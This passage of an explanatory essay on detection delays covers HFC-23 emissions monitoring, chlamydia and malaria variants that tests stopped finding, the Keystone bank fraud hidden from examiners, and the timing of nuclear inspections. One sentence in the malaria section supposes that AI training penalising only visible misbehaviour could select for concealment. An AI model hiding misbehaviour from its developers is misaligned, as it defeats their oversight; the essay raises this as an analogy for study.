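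There are too few stations to settle the matter. Regional estimates covered only 43 per cent of global emissions in 2023, which leaves about 8,000 tonnes without a known location. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have no recent estimates from atmospheric measurements, but together they reported only 7 per cent of the by-product, or some 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of that, more than 6,000 tonnes would still be unaccounted for. These emissions could come from parts of China beyond the range of the Gosan station, from by-product that factories never reported, or from another source.

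The governments now know that far more HFC-23 is reaching the air than they have reported, so the delay in detection is over. But they don't have a list of the places it comes from, and without one they can do little.

After the CFC-11 affair, Ray Weiss, one of the scientists leading the AGAGE measurement network, told the University of Bristol (2021) that the treaty's members were taking steps to expand measurements in key regions. Progress since then has been poor. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

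Governments decide whether to allow monitoring stations in their own countries, though they cannot alter samples taken abroad. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on issues such as arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. They encouraged one another to share measurements of HFC-23 voluntarily and asked the scientists for another report on the gas.

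## Bacteria and parasites that tests stopped finding

Unlike the air samplers that exposed the CFC-11 producers, a medical test affects what it is used to detect. Doctors treat patients who test positive, which stops those infections from spreading, while strains that the test misses keep spreading. Testing can therefore make undetectable strains more common, as it seems to have done with a sexually transmitted bacterium in Sweden and with malaria parasites in the Horn of Africa. Both cases are evidence against the claim that pathogens do not hide.

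### The chlamydia variant that two tests missed

*Chlamydia trachomatis* is a bacterium that spreads through sex. Many infected people have no symptoms, but without treatment it can cause infertility and ectopic pregnancies, in which an embryo implants outside the womb. Laboratories usually look for it by copying a chosen stretch of its DNA until there is enough to measure. If the bacterium lacks that stretch, there is nothing to copy and the result is negative.

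Abbott and Roche each made a widely used test that targeted part of the plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes the plasmid as an attractive target because each bacterium has four to eight copies of it. But some Swedish bacteria had lost 377 letters of plasmid DNA, including the part that both tests targeted.

In 2006 the county of Halland, on Sweden's west coast, recorded an unexpected 25 per cent fall in cases. This led two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, to run samples through both the usual Abbott test and another that detects a gene on the chromosome. Thirteen per cent of the samples were positive only on the second test.

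Some other counties used a third test, from Becton Dickinson (BD), which looks for a different part of the plasmid and does find the variant. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, compared the share of tests that were positive in the first half of each year:

| Test used in the county | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
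| BD | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Positive results became rarer only where laboratories used the tests that missed the variant. Herrmann and colleagues also measured the variant's share of infections in 12 counties in late 2006 and early 2007. It was 20 to 64 per cent in the eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and 7 to 19 per cent in the four that had used BD tests. If the choice of test made no difference, the chance of all eight ranking above all four would be 1 in 495. However, that calculation treats the counties as independent, and infections spread between them when people have sex across county borders.

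The tests may not be the whole explanation. The variant's share was highest in Dalarna, where Herrmann and colleagues thought it might have been present longer than elsewhere. They also left open whether it had a biological advantage of its own. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, an article about a later outbreak, attributes the variant's advantage to the failed diagnoses and reports an estimate that it emerged between 2000 and 2002, which would make the detection delay four to six years.

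Some counties changed their tests in late 2006, and Abbott and Roche released redesigned tests in 2008. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* reports that recorded cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007. That increase of about 14,500 is well above the roughly 8,000 infections the tests are thought to have missed in 2006. Clinics were presumably also finding infections left over from earlier years, and chlamydia was becoming more common anyway.

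Thirteen years after the Swedish discovery, Finnish laboratories found a chlamydia variant that escaped another company's test, the Aptima Combo 2, because of a change to a single letter of the targeted gene. Unemo, Getman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Letter to the editor* that the test might have missed 6 to 10 per cent of Finnish cases. By that summer the variant was widespread in Norway and may have originated there, according to *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection*.

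### How a test makes a rare variant common

Suppose a test leads to the treatment of 80 per cent of ordinary infections, before they can spread, and of none of the variant's. All untreated infections cause the same number of new ones. Out of every 100 ordinary infections only 20 are left to spread, compared with all 100 of the variant's, so in each generation of infections the ratio of variant to ordinary grows by a factor of

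1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the variant starts as 1 infection in 100, the ratio is 1 to 99, then 5 to 99, then 25 to 99. The table assumes that 1,000 people are infected in every generation.

| Generation | Variant's share | Ordinary infections | Infections the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 990 | 792 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 952 | 762 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 798 | 639 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 442 | 354 |
| 4 | 86.3% | 137 | 109 |

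As many people are infected as before, but health officials see only the last column, where an 86 per cent fall in cases over four generations looks like a success. Halland had a smaller fall of this kind, and the county was fortunate that someone found it suspicious. If the variant had spread in addition to the ordinary infections, and those had stayed at 990, the test would have found 792 cases in every generation and officials would have seen no fall at all.

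Real variants spread more slowly than this, because many infected people never take a test and others infect someone before they do. If testing led to treatment for only 20 per cent of ordinary infections, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.25 per generation. The variant would then need more than seven generations, rather than about one, to grow from 1 to 5 per cent of infections.

### Malaria parasites without the telltale protein

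The parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* causes most malaria deaths. Where there is no microscope, health workers usually diagnose it with a rapid test, a strip that shows a line if a drop of blood contains a protein called HRP2. The parasite releases a lot of HRP2, and also a similar protein, HRP3, which sometimes produces the line too. Parasites that have lost the genes for both proteins, *hrp2* and *hrp3*, do not produce the line. Researchers first reported such parasites in patients in 2010, in Peru.

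Eritrea introduced the rapid tests in 2006. In 2014 its malaria programme began to receive reports of negative results from patients whose parasites were clearly visible under a microscope. The health ministry first suspected the tests but ruled out poor storage and faulty batches. In March 2016 Berhane, Anderson and colleagues examined 50 patients with confirmed infections at two hospitals (*Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*, 2018). The HRP2 test missed 31 of them, 21 out of 26 at one hospital and 10 out of 24 at the other. The parasites in all 31 lacked both genes. The test detected the infection in the other 19 patients, whose parasites had *hrp2* intact.

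A much larger survey followed in neighbouring Ethiopia. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues enrolled 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities in 2017 and 2018 (*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, 2021). Each person had two rapid tests from the same finger prick. Both could detect HRP2, and one could also detect LDH, a parasite enzyme. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *P. falciparum*, 361 (13.3 per cent) were negative for HRP2 on both tests but positive for LDH.

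A missing HRP2 line can have other causes, such as a very light infection, so the researchers checked a subset of the samples in the laboratory. About 73 per cent of those with this pattern really did lack *hrp2*. The share of all infections that an HRP2 test would miss because of the lost gene was therefore about

13.3% × 0.73 ≈ 9.7%.

It varied widely by region, from 1.1 per cent in Gambella to 11.5 per cent in Amhara and 14.9 per cent in Tigray.

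A single survey cannot show a variant spreading, but the parasites' DNA contained indirect evidence that one had. When a mutation spreads quickly, sexual reproduction has little time to reshuffle the DNA on either side of it, so that DNA spreads too. Feleke and colleagues found that parasites without *hrp2* had almost identical DNA for 28,000 letters beside the deletion, whereas parasites with the gene differed from one another within a much shorter distance. They inferred that a single deletion had spread recently, probably because of the policy of treating people according to an HRP2 test.

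Deletions of *hrp3* were more common than deletions of *hrp2* and looked older. Use of the test can't explain them, because it still detects parasites that have lost only *hrp3*. The test didn't create the first parasites without *hrp2* either. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that some were circulating before the test came into wide use, and in Peru they arose where health workers had never relied on it. In Ethiopia the test seems to have favoured parasites that already existed.

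More recent Ethiopian figures are higher. *A Countrywide Survey of hrp2/3 Deletions and kelch13 Mutations Co-occurrence in Ethiopia* found that about 22 per cent of 233 samples lacked both genes. *High prevalence and emerging positive association of kelch13 R622I*, which covers two north-western districts, found that 39 per cent of 903 infections were negative on the HRP2 test. The places and methods differ too much for these numbers to establish a trend. The second study also found that parasites with a mutation for partial drug resistance were more likely than others to be missed by the test, so some patients may have an infection that is hard both to detect and to cure.

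### When to change the test

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to stop relying on HRP2 tests once the tests miss more than 5 per cent of cases because parasites have lost the genes. According to slides from the malaria research network MESA (2025), the figure was chosen because the alternative tests, which look for LDH, have been less sensitive, so a country that switched too early would miss more infections than before. At around 5 per cent, HRP2 tests miss about as many infections through lost genes as LDH tests would through lower sensitivity. By this standard, Tigray and Amhara needed a new test in 2018 but Gambella did not.

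Until recently there were few alternatives to HRP2 tests, which WHO (2026) said had missed up to 80 per cent of cases in parts of the Horn of Africa. In April it announced that it had approved, for quality and safety, three new tests that detect LDH, a protein it said the parasite cannot easily lose.

How quickly a country reaches the threshold depends on how much malaria it has. Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, simulated how long the share of missed cases would take to rise from 1 to 5 per cent if health workers used only HRP2 tests. In 73 of 106 countries, at least one region reached 5 per cent within 20 years. The parts of central and western Africa with the most malaria took more than 40 years. People there often have some immunity and carry the parasite without feeling ill, so test results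 determine treatment for fewer infections. Many also carry several strains at once, and one strain that still makes HRP2 is enough to turn the test positive.

The same researchers estimated that losing *hrp2* has a small cost: parasites without it cause 96.4 per cent as many new infections as ordinary ones. If *t* is the share of ordinary infections that people treat because of the test, the ratio of variant to ordinary now changes in each generation by a factor of

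0.964 ÷ (1 − *t*).

The variant becomes more common whenever *t* is above 3.6 per cent. With 80 per cent treated, the factor is 4.8 instead of 5, a negligible difference. If the country withdraws the test, the variant declines much more slowly than it can spread under testing, because the ratio shrinks by only 3.6 per cent per generation and takes about 19 generations to halve.

Eritrea withdrew its HRP2 tests in mid-2016. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that three years later 9.4 per cent of 715 samples lacked *hrp2*, compared with 62 per cent of those from 50 patients in 2016. If lacking the gene puts parasites at the estimated disadvantage, a fall of that size would take about 75 generations. A malaria parasite needs at least about a month to pass through a person and a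 mosquito, so there was time for perhaps 40. Laboratory experiments have suggested a disadvantage of up to 10 per cent, which would make the fall quicker, but much of the difference between the surveys probably comes from where the samples were taken. The two hospitals in the first survey had too few patients to provide samples for the second. In one zone with an earlier genetic survey, the share fell from 10.8 per cent in 2013–2014 to 6.4 per cent, which is a more believable decline. Across the country, 7.6 per cent of parasites still lacked both *hrp2* and *hrp3*, so Eritrea could not go back to the old test.

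### Hiding without a plan

For the people doing the testing, the effect was much like that of deception. Repeating the Abbott test would never have exposed the Swedish variant, even though the bacterium had no plan to avoid it. Selection can produce concealment without intention wherever things vary, multiply and disappear when a test finds them, and perhaps also where AI training penalises only the misbehaviour that developers can see.

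The lack of intention still makes the variant easier to detect. The Swedish variant had lost the target of two tests but kept the target of a third, which laboratories in other counties were already using. Anyone planning to escape detection would have found out about the third test. The variant also could not prepare for a new test, so laboratories detected it as soon as they changed the target, and they will keep detecting it unless another mutation happens to remove the new target.

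A pathogen also cannot pause to avoid detection, as an embezzler might by not stealing for a month during an inspection. The Eritrean patients whose parasites the tests missed had about as many parasites in their blood as the other patients, and almost all of them felt ill. They came to hospital, where a technician could see the parasites under a microscope.

The delay depends on the test, unlike the incubation period of mad cow disease. A malaria test's accuracy in past patients doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in future ones, because using the test can change the parasite population. When Eritrea sent its rapid tests back to a laboratory, they passed every check against reference samples, but the parasites in patients no longer matched those in the laboratory.

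Watson and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from drug treatment, where doctors combine medicines so that a parasite would have to become resistant to both at once. A test that looks for both HRP2 and LDH would work the same way. Combining two targets gives less protection if parasites that lack one tend to lack the other, as with HRP2 and HRP3. HRP3 might have served as a backup target, but in the African surveys that Watson and colleagues collected, 41 per cent of the parasites without *hrp2* also lacked *hrp3*, compared with 5 per cent of the rest.

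## The First National Bank of Keystone: an insolvency hidden from examiners

The managers of a failing bank usually know when examiners will arrive and which records they will want to see, so they can alter the records first. Managers at the First National Bank of Keystone, in a poor rural part of West Virginia, hid their bank's losses this way for years. The regulator closed the bank on 1 September 1999 after finding that nearly half the assets in its accounts did not belong to it.

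### Why an insolvent bank can stay open

A bank's assets are mostly loans, and its debts are mostly its customers' deposits. The difference between the two is its *capital*. Suppose a bank has loans worth $100 million and owes depositors $90 million, so its capital is $10 million. If borrowers default on $15 million, the remaining loans are worth $85 million. The bank is then *insolvent*, meaning that it owes more than it owns, and it can no longer repay everyone.

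Nothing visible need happen on the day a bank becomes insolvent. Depositors rarely all want their money at once, and the bank can pay those who do from its cash, borrowers' repayments or new deposits. American depositors also have little reason to check whether their bank is solvent, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government body that collects premiums from banks, repays insured deposits if a bank fails.

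Insiders can profit from this arrangement. At a hearing after Keystone failed, James Leach, chairman of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, said the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s had shown that insiders often learn of a bank's problems before outsiders do and, while insured deposits keep coming in, have an interest in paying generous salaries (*Recent Bank Failures and Regulatory Initiatives*, 2000).

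### Seven years of examinations

Keystone was a community bank with $107 million in assets in 1992. The next year it began buying risky home loans from other lenders, bundling them and selling investors shares in the bundles, a process known as securitisation. By 1998 it had put more than $2.6 billion of loans into 19 bundles, according to the *Notice of Assessment of a Civil Money Penalty*, which sets out charges brought against Keystone's auditor in 2004 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks. Keystone kept a share in each bundle that paid out only after the other investors had been paid. Pasley writes in *Trapped in a hole of their own digging*, an extract from his book on the failure, that none of the 19 deals succeeded.

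The OCC examined Keystone every year from 1992 and repeatedly found unsafe practices and broken rules, according to Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2000), which summarises the review that the Treasury's Inspector General had to conduct because the failure was so expensive. The main warnings and the events of the last months were as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The OCC raises concerns about record-keeping soon after the first securitisation |
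| March 1998 | The OCC fines directors for filing inaccurate financial reports |
| May 1998 | Keystone agrees to hire a national accounting firm, which is to check how the bank's loan records compare with those of outside companies |
| April 1999 | The accounting firm, Grant Thornton, approves the accounts for 1998 |
| 21 June 1999 | The OCC and the FDIC begin a full examination |
| 12 and 15 August 1999 | Employees remove and bury bank records |
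| Late August 1999 | The outside companies send their own records to the OCC |
| 1 September 1999 | The OCC closes the bank |

Bank Director's *The Collapse of Keystone* reports that investigators later concluded Keystone had been insolvent for nearly three years before it closed. That would date the insolvency to late 1996, so the 1997 and 1998 examinations both missed it. The OCC at first refused to let the FDIC join the 1998 examination, but soon relented.

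Keystone's reported assets grew tenfold in about seven years, to $1.1 billion, doubling roughly every two years. Nobody has established that the losses grew at the same rate, but if they did, they would have nearly tripled while the bank was insolvent.

### How losses came to look like profits

Officers of the bank embezzled millions of dollars, and the securitisations lost more. According to the OCC's charges, senior managers hid the losses by counting another bank's loans as Keystone's assets. From March 1998, Keystone had been buying loans on behalf of United National Bank of Wheeling, West Virginia, with United's money. Keystone planned to buy these loans from United when it was ready to securitise them. Demand for such securities dried up in late 1998, so the purchase never took place, but Keystone listed the loans as its own. (When it closed the bank, the OCC described the missing loans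 as ones Keystone had already sold.) The arrangement with United began more than a year after the estimated date of insolvency, so the managers must have hidden the earlier losses another way.

When a bank claims a loan it does not own, it overstates its capital by the value of the loan and its income by the interest. In 1998, Keystone reported receiving about $99 million from the companies that collected its loan payments, far more than it actually received. As the bank lost more money, its managers had to claim more loans and report more interest on them.

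The accounts therefore made the bank look unusually healthy. Its reported capital ratio at the end of March 1999 was 16.5 per cent, and in earlier years it had ranked among the most profitable banks in the country, according to American Banker's *West Virginia Bank, Once a Profit Leader, Shut by OCC*. Each new false loan made Keystone's indicators look better, whereas new emissions of CFC-11 at least slowed the fall in its concentration. Treasury OIG's *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004) reviews seven bank failures and lists Keystone as one of three where apparent profitability delayed the regulator's response.

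The false loans also disabled a legal safeguard. Since the early 1990s, American regulators have had to sort banks into five categories by capital and impose harsher restrictions on a bank each time it drops a category. Keystone stayed in the second-highest category, "adequately capitalized", until the OCC struck out the loans it could not verify. The bank then fell straight to the lowest. The restrictions that should have applied as its capital fell never took effect, because they depended on a capital figure that the managers had falsified.

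Even without fraud, banks' own reports can be badly wrong. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, looked at 39 failed banks and found that regulators could not tell from the banks' reports how far their finances had deteriorated. After the banks failed, the FDIC revalued their assets, and the allowance for losses rose from $2.1 billion to $9.4 billion.

Examiners at Keystone could not verify $515 million of loans. Subtracting these from reported assets of $1.1 billion leaves about $585 million, while the bank owed depositors $880.9 million, according to the OCC's *FDIC Announces Receivership of First National Bank of Keystone, Keystone, West Virginia* (1999). The insurance fund lost much more than this shortfall of almost $300 million, so many of the remaining assets were presumably worth less than the accounts showed. The first estimate of the fund's loss was $750 to $850 million. The estimate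 had fallen to $651 million by February 2004, and the FDIC later put the loss at $563.1 million, according to National Mortgage News' *OCC Fines Grant Thornton for Keystone Audits*.

### Armed guards and buried records

The Comptroller, John Hawke, said that bank officers had tried to intimidate his examiners and had watched them with video cameras. Armed guards hired by the bank followed the examiners, and somebody searched their rubbish, according to American Banker's *Comptroller Says Examiners Handled Keystone Properly*.

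The bank's chief operating officer, Terry Lee Church, told employees to alter records, withhold others and lie to the examiners about certain transactions. In August 1999 she had workers from her hardware store and her farm help bank staff remove and bury documents, some of which had been stored in a schoolhouse. Federal investigators dug up records on her farm that autumn. A jury convicted her of obstructing the examination, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Church* (2001).

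Obstruction of this kind is itself evidence that something is wrong, whereas a disease gives no such evidence while it incubates. Donna Tanoue, who chaired the FDIC, told the House committee that managers who obstruct examiners are the leading warning sign of fraud. But the OCC had dealt with uncooperative managers at Keystone for years without discovering the insolvency. Laurence Meyer of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, told the same hearing that "the examination process is not designed to ferret out fraud". Examiners mostly judged how a bank managed its risks and relied heavily on auditors for the accuracy of the accounts.

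### Asking the loan servicers

Keystone used *loan servicers* to collect most of its loan payments. These are outside companies that take borrowers' payments, pass the money to whoever owns the loan and keep their own records of the owner. Two servicers, Advanta and Compu-Link, handled most of the loans. When examiners noticed discrepancies in Keystone's books in the summer of 1999, they asked these two companies how much the bank owned. The companies gave a figure hundreds of millions of dollars lower than the bank had reported. The OCC closed the bank within days.

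The servicers' records, like air samples from Mauna Loa, could not be altered by the people hiding the problem. Burying the bank's own copies left those records intact.

However, the auditor, Grant Thornton, had seen much of the same evidence five months earlier. According to the OCC, Advanta told the firm in March 1999 that it was servicing $6 million of Keystone's loans, whereas the bank's books showed $242 million. On 7 April the firm's audit manager called an Advanta employee about the difference and spoke for three minutes. The employee then sent an email listing another $236 million of loans under United's name. The audit manager wrote on a copy that the employee had said these loans actually belonged to Keystone. Nobody at Grant Thornton asked for written confirmation, and the firm approved the accounts the same month. It also told the OCC that the balance sheet was "the most accurate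 it has been in three years", according to American Banker's *One Year Later Fallout from Keystone Failure Continues*.

Compu-Link's reply was also misleading, but in this case because the auditor's question was too vague to expose the fraud. The letter asked for the balance of "the loans serviced by you" without asking who owned them. Compu-Link answered $227 million, of which more than $200 million belonged to United. The company had accurate records and showed no sign of wanting to deceive the auditor.

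Grant Thornton contested the charges. Its spokeswoman complained, according to National Mortgage News, that the OCC had ignored an administrative judge who had found that Keystone's managers committed a "pervasive fraud" to confuse auditors and examiners. A federal appeals court set aside the firm's fine in 2008.

If the OCC's account is right, at least the last five months of the delay were measurement delay as well as adversarial delay. There is a strong case for counting more of the delay as both, because the May 1998 agreement had already called for a check against the servicers' records. Asking the servicers every year would probably have exposed the false claim to United's loans within a year of its invention, but it is less clear that it would have exposed the insolvency. Managers who expected the question might have hidden the losses elsewhere, for instance by overvaluing the bank's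 share in the old bundles, a value that no servicer could have checked for the examiners.

### Payments that cannot be faked

A bank's need for cash also limits its ability to hide an insolvency. A manager can invent a loan by writing it into the accounts, but the false loan brings in no money to pay employees, depositors who make withdrawals, or other creditors.

If Keystone paid 6 per cent interest on its $880.9 million of deposits, it owed depositors about $53 million a year. The $585 million of assets left after removing the false loans would have had to earn 9 per cent to cover that. If those assets were worth only about $318 million (the deposits minus the insurance fund's $563 million loss), they would have had to earn nearly 17 per cent. A bank that cannot earn that much has to pay its old depositors with money from new ones, and its shortfall grows by at least the interest on it.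 At 6 per cent, the shortfall would double in about 12 years even with no theft or further bad loans.

A bank can no longer hide its insolvency once it owes more in a single day than it can raise. Its creditors largely decide when that happens. Uninsured depositors can bring it about very quickly, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but insured depositors have less reason to leave, so the limit can be years away. Keystone does not seem to have reached it. The bank was still paying dividends between April 1999 and its closure, and the servicers' records ended the fraud. Forced payment limits how long a loss can be hidden only when whoever is hiding it owes money.

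### How much fraud nobody detects

Keystone may be unusual, since people know about it only because examiners eventually found the fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose them than might be expected, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not be relied on to do so. Keystone fits this pattern because an industry regulator found the fraud that the auditor had missed.

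The same three economists later estimated how many frauds never come to light, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients then came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron, and journalists and investors searched the companies' accounts for the next scandal.

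The economists counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. The share of frauds detected under ordinary scrutiny is then

rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients.

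If 2 per cent of the other companies had an exposed fraud and 6 per cent of the former Andersen clients did, ordinary scrutiny would be finding one fraud in three. The actual results depended on what counted as fraud:

| Measure of fraud | Cases | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
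| SEC enforcement actions | 59 | 52% |

New auditors were most likely to find problems of the first two kinds, so the economists used those for their best estimate of the detection rate, 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45 per cent). In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by 0.33 gives about 10 per cent committing one, detected or not.

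Both assumptions could be wrong. The true detection rate is lower than 33 per cent if some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, and higher if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. The economists compared eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. The extra scrutiny might also have exposed frauds that would have come out a little later anyway. In that case, former Andersen clients should have had fewer exposed frauds than other companies from 2004 to 2006, but the rates were similar.

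The definition of fraud is a weaker point. Companies nearly always settle these cases before a court rules on whether anyone meant to deceive, and a corrected account may have been an honest misjudgement. Most serious misreporting probably goes undetected, but how much of it is deliberate concealment is uncertain.

Statistics on how long frauds last include only detected frauds, so they understate the delay. Suppose investigators find three of nine frauds, after one, two and three years, and never find the other six. The median duration of the detected frauds is two years, but the median detection delay for all nine has no finite value, because more than half are never detected. If the economists' estimate is roughly right, the median delay for corporate fraud in general has no finite value either.

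The bias is worse when fraud is becoming more common. Frauds that took ten years to find began when fraud was rarer, so they make up too small a share of the cases found this year. Epidemiologists had a similar problem with the first 14 vCJD patients, who might have been only the fastest to fall ill. They could wait for slower cases to appear, but an embezzler who repays the money or retires may never appear in any statistics.

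A bank's failure does not necessarily expose fraud either. Treasury OIG found evidence of fraud at three of the seven failed banks it reviewed, but in two of those three cases it learned of the fraud only after completing its review. One of the two was Mechanics National Bank in California, which failed in April 1994. Several of its former officials were facing recent indictments when OIG published its summary in May 2004.

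## Nuclear safeguards: inspection planned against someone who hides

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, estimates how long a country would need to turn material from a civilian plant into parts for a bomb, and tries to check often enough to notice before then. Keystone's examiners, by contrast, came once a year, however much its managers could do between visits. The IAEA's checks, known as *safeguards*, apply in almost every country that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

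### How long a cheat would need

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope bomb makers need, and enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms defines highly enriched uranium as containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent.

A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. The *conversion time* is how long it would take to turn the material into the bomb's metal parts. The *timeliness goal* is how soon the agency aims to detect a diversion, meaning the removal of material from peaceful use.

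| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

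The quantities and conversion times come from the current glossary, and the goals come from an earlier edition (IAEA, 2001). Inspectors should still normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The goals only loosely match the conversion times. Someone who took highly enriched uranium oxide the day after a monthly visit could finish the metal parts at least a week before the next one. The conversion times are otherwise cautious, because they assume that the cheat has already built the workshops, tested the process and assembled the rest of the bomb, and they leave out the time to transport the material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* criticises the significant quantities as too high. If they are, a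 country could make a bomb from less material than the inspectors are trying to detect.

The glossary also lists ways to hide a diversion, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Keystone's managers did much the same when they counted another bank's loans as their own.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings the routine inspections had not covered.

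Iraq was hiding this programme, so the delay in detecting it was adversarial. It was also measurement delay, because the agency looked mainly where Iraq had told it to look. More frequent visits to the declared stores would not have exposed the programme. A country's list of its own nuclear sites, like a bank's own accounts, can leave out what its author wants to hide.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) found that the most significant changes in safeguards came after 1991 and altered "the verification philosophy" as well as the inspectors' daily work. Previously the agency had concentrated on whether a country's declaration was correct. In 1993 it began a programme to establish whether declarations were also complete, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adds this protocol to its ordinary safeguards agreement must tell the agency about more of its activities, including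 uranium mining, and let inspectors into more places.

Completeness is harder to establish than correctness. Inspectors can weigh the uranium in a store, but they cannot visit every building in a country. The agency therefore looks at a country's whole nuclear industry and identifies the routes by which the country could obtain material for a bomb. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work in a country that applies the protocol, it can conclude that all the nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

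### Choosing the date of an inspection

Suppose an inspector will certainly find any violation at a plant at the end of the year, and can also visit once during the year, exposing any violation that has already begun. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) treats the timing of that visit as a game in which the violator tries to maximize the delay before detection and the inspector tries to minimize it.

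If violations start at random, like faults in a machine, the best inspection date is the middle of the year. A fault then goes undetected for at most half a year before the next check, and for 0.25 years on average. A violator who knows the date will start on 1 January, or just after the inspection, and go undetected for the full half year.

The inspector can do better by choosing the date at random, but not with equal chances for every day. Let *t* be the date as a fraction of the year. The best density is

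1 ÷ (1 − *t*), for *t* between 0 and 1 − 1/e,

where e is about 2.718. The chances add up to 1, because the integral of this density from 0 to 1 − 1/e is ln(e). The visit becomes more likely as the year goes on, until 1 − 1/e, or 0.63 of the year, which falls on 19 August. After that the inspector never comes, because the year-end check is close enough.

To see why this works, suppose the violation starts at time *s*. If no visit follows, the delay is 1 − *s*. A visit at a later time *t* shortens it by 1 − *t*. The chance of a visit in a short interval d*t* is d*t* ÷ (1 − *t*), so that interval reduces the expected delay by

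(1 − *t*) × d*t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = d*t*.

Every interval of the same length therefore saves the same amount. Adding them up from *s* to 1 − 1/e gives a total saving of 1 − 1/e − *s*, and the expected delay is

(1 − *s*) − (1 − 1/e − *s*) = 1/e ≈ 0.37 years.

The starting time cancels out, so a violator can expect the same delay from starting on any day up to 19 August, and a shorter one from starting later. Knowing the formula doesn't help the violator either, so the inspector can publish it and keep only the inspection date secret.

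No other schedule guarantees a shorter expected delay. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) prove this in *Inspection Games over Time* by giving the violator's best reply. The violator starts on 1 January with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time *s*, earlier than the cut-off, with density 1 ÷ (e(1 − *s*)²). The expected delay is then at least 1/e whatever date the inspector chooses.

Guarding against a strategist makes the schedule worse against chance. If violations start at random, a share of 1 − 1/e begin before the cut-off and have an expected delay of 1/e. The remaining 1/e begin later and wait half of the remaining time on average, or 1/(2e). The mean is

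(1 − 1/e) × 1/e + 1/e × 1/(2e) = 0.233 + 0.068 ≈ 0.30 years.

| Inspection date | Mean delay, random starts | Longest mean delay a violator can get |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year, known in advance | 0.25 years | 0.50 years |
| Best random date | 0.30 years | 0.37 years |

The random date adds 18 days of delay if nobody is trying to cheat and shortens the delay by 48 days if somebody is. An inspector should therefore prefer it if the chance of facing someone who is trying to cheat is above about 28 per cent. Below that figure, Wiener's complaint about treating nature as a cheat applies. This threshold assumes that each day of delay does equal harm. If the danger doubles repeatedly, long delays matter more than they do in an average.

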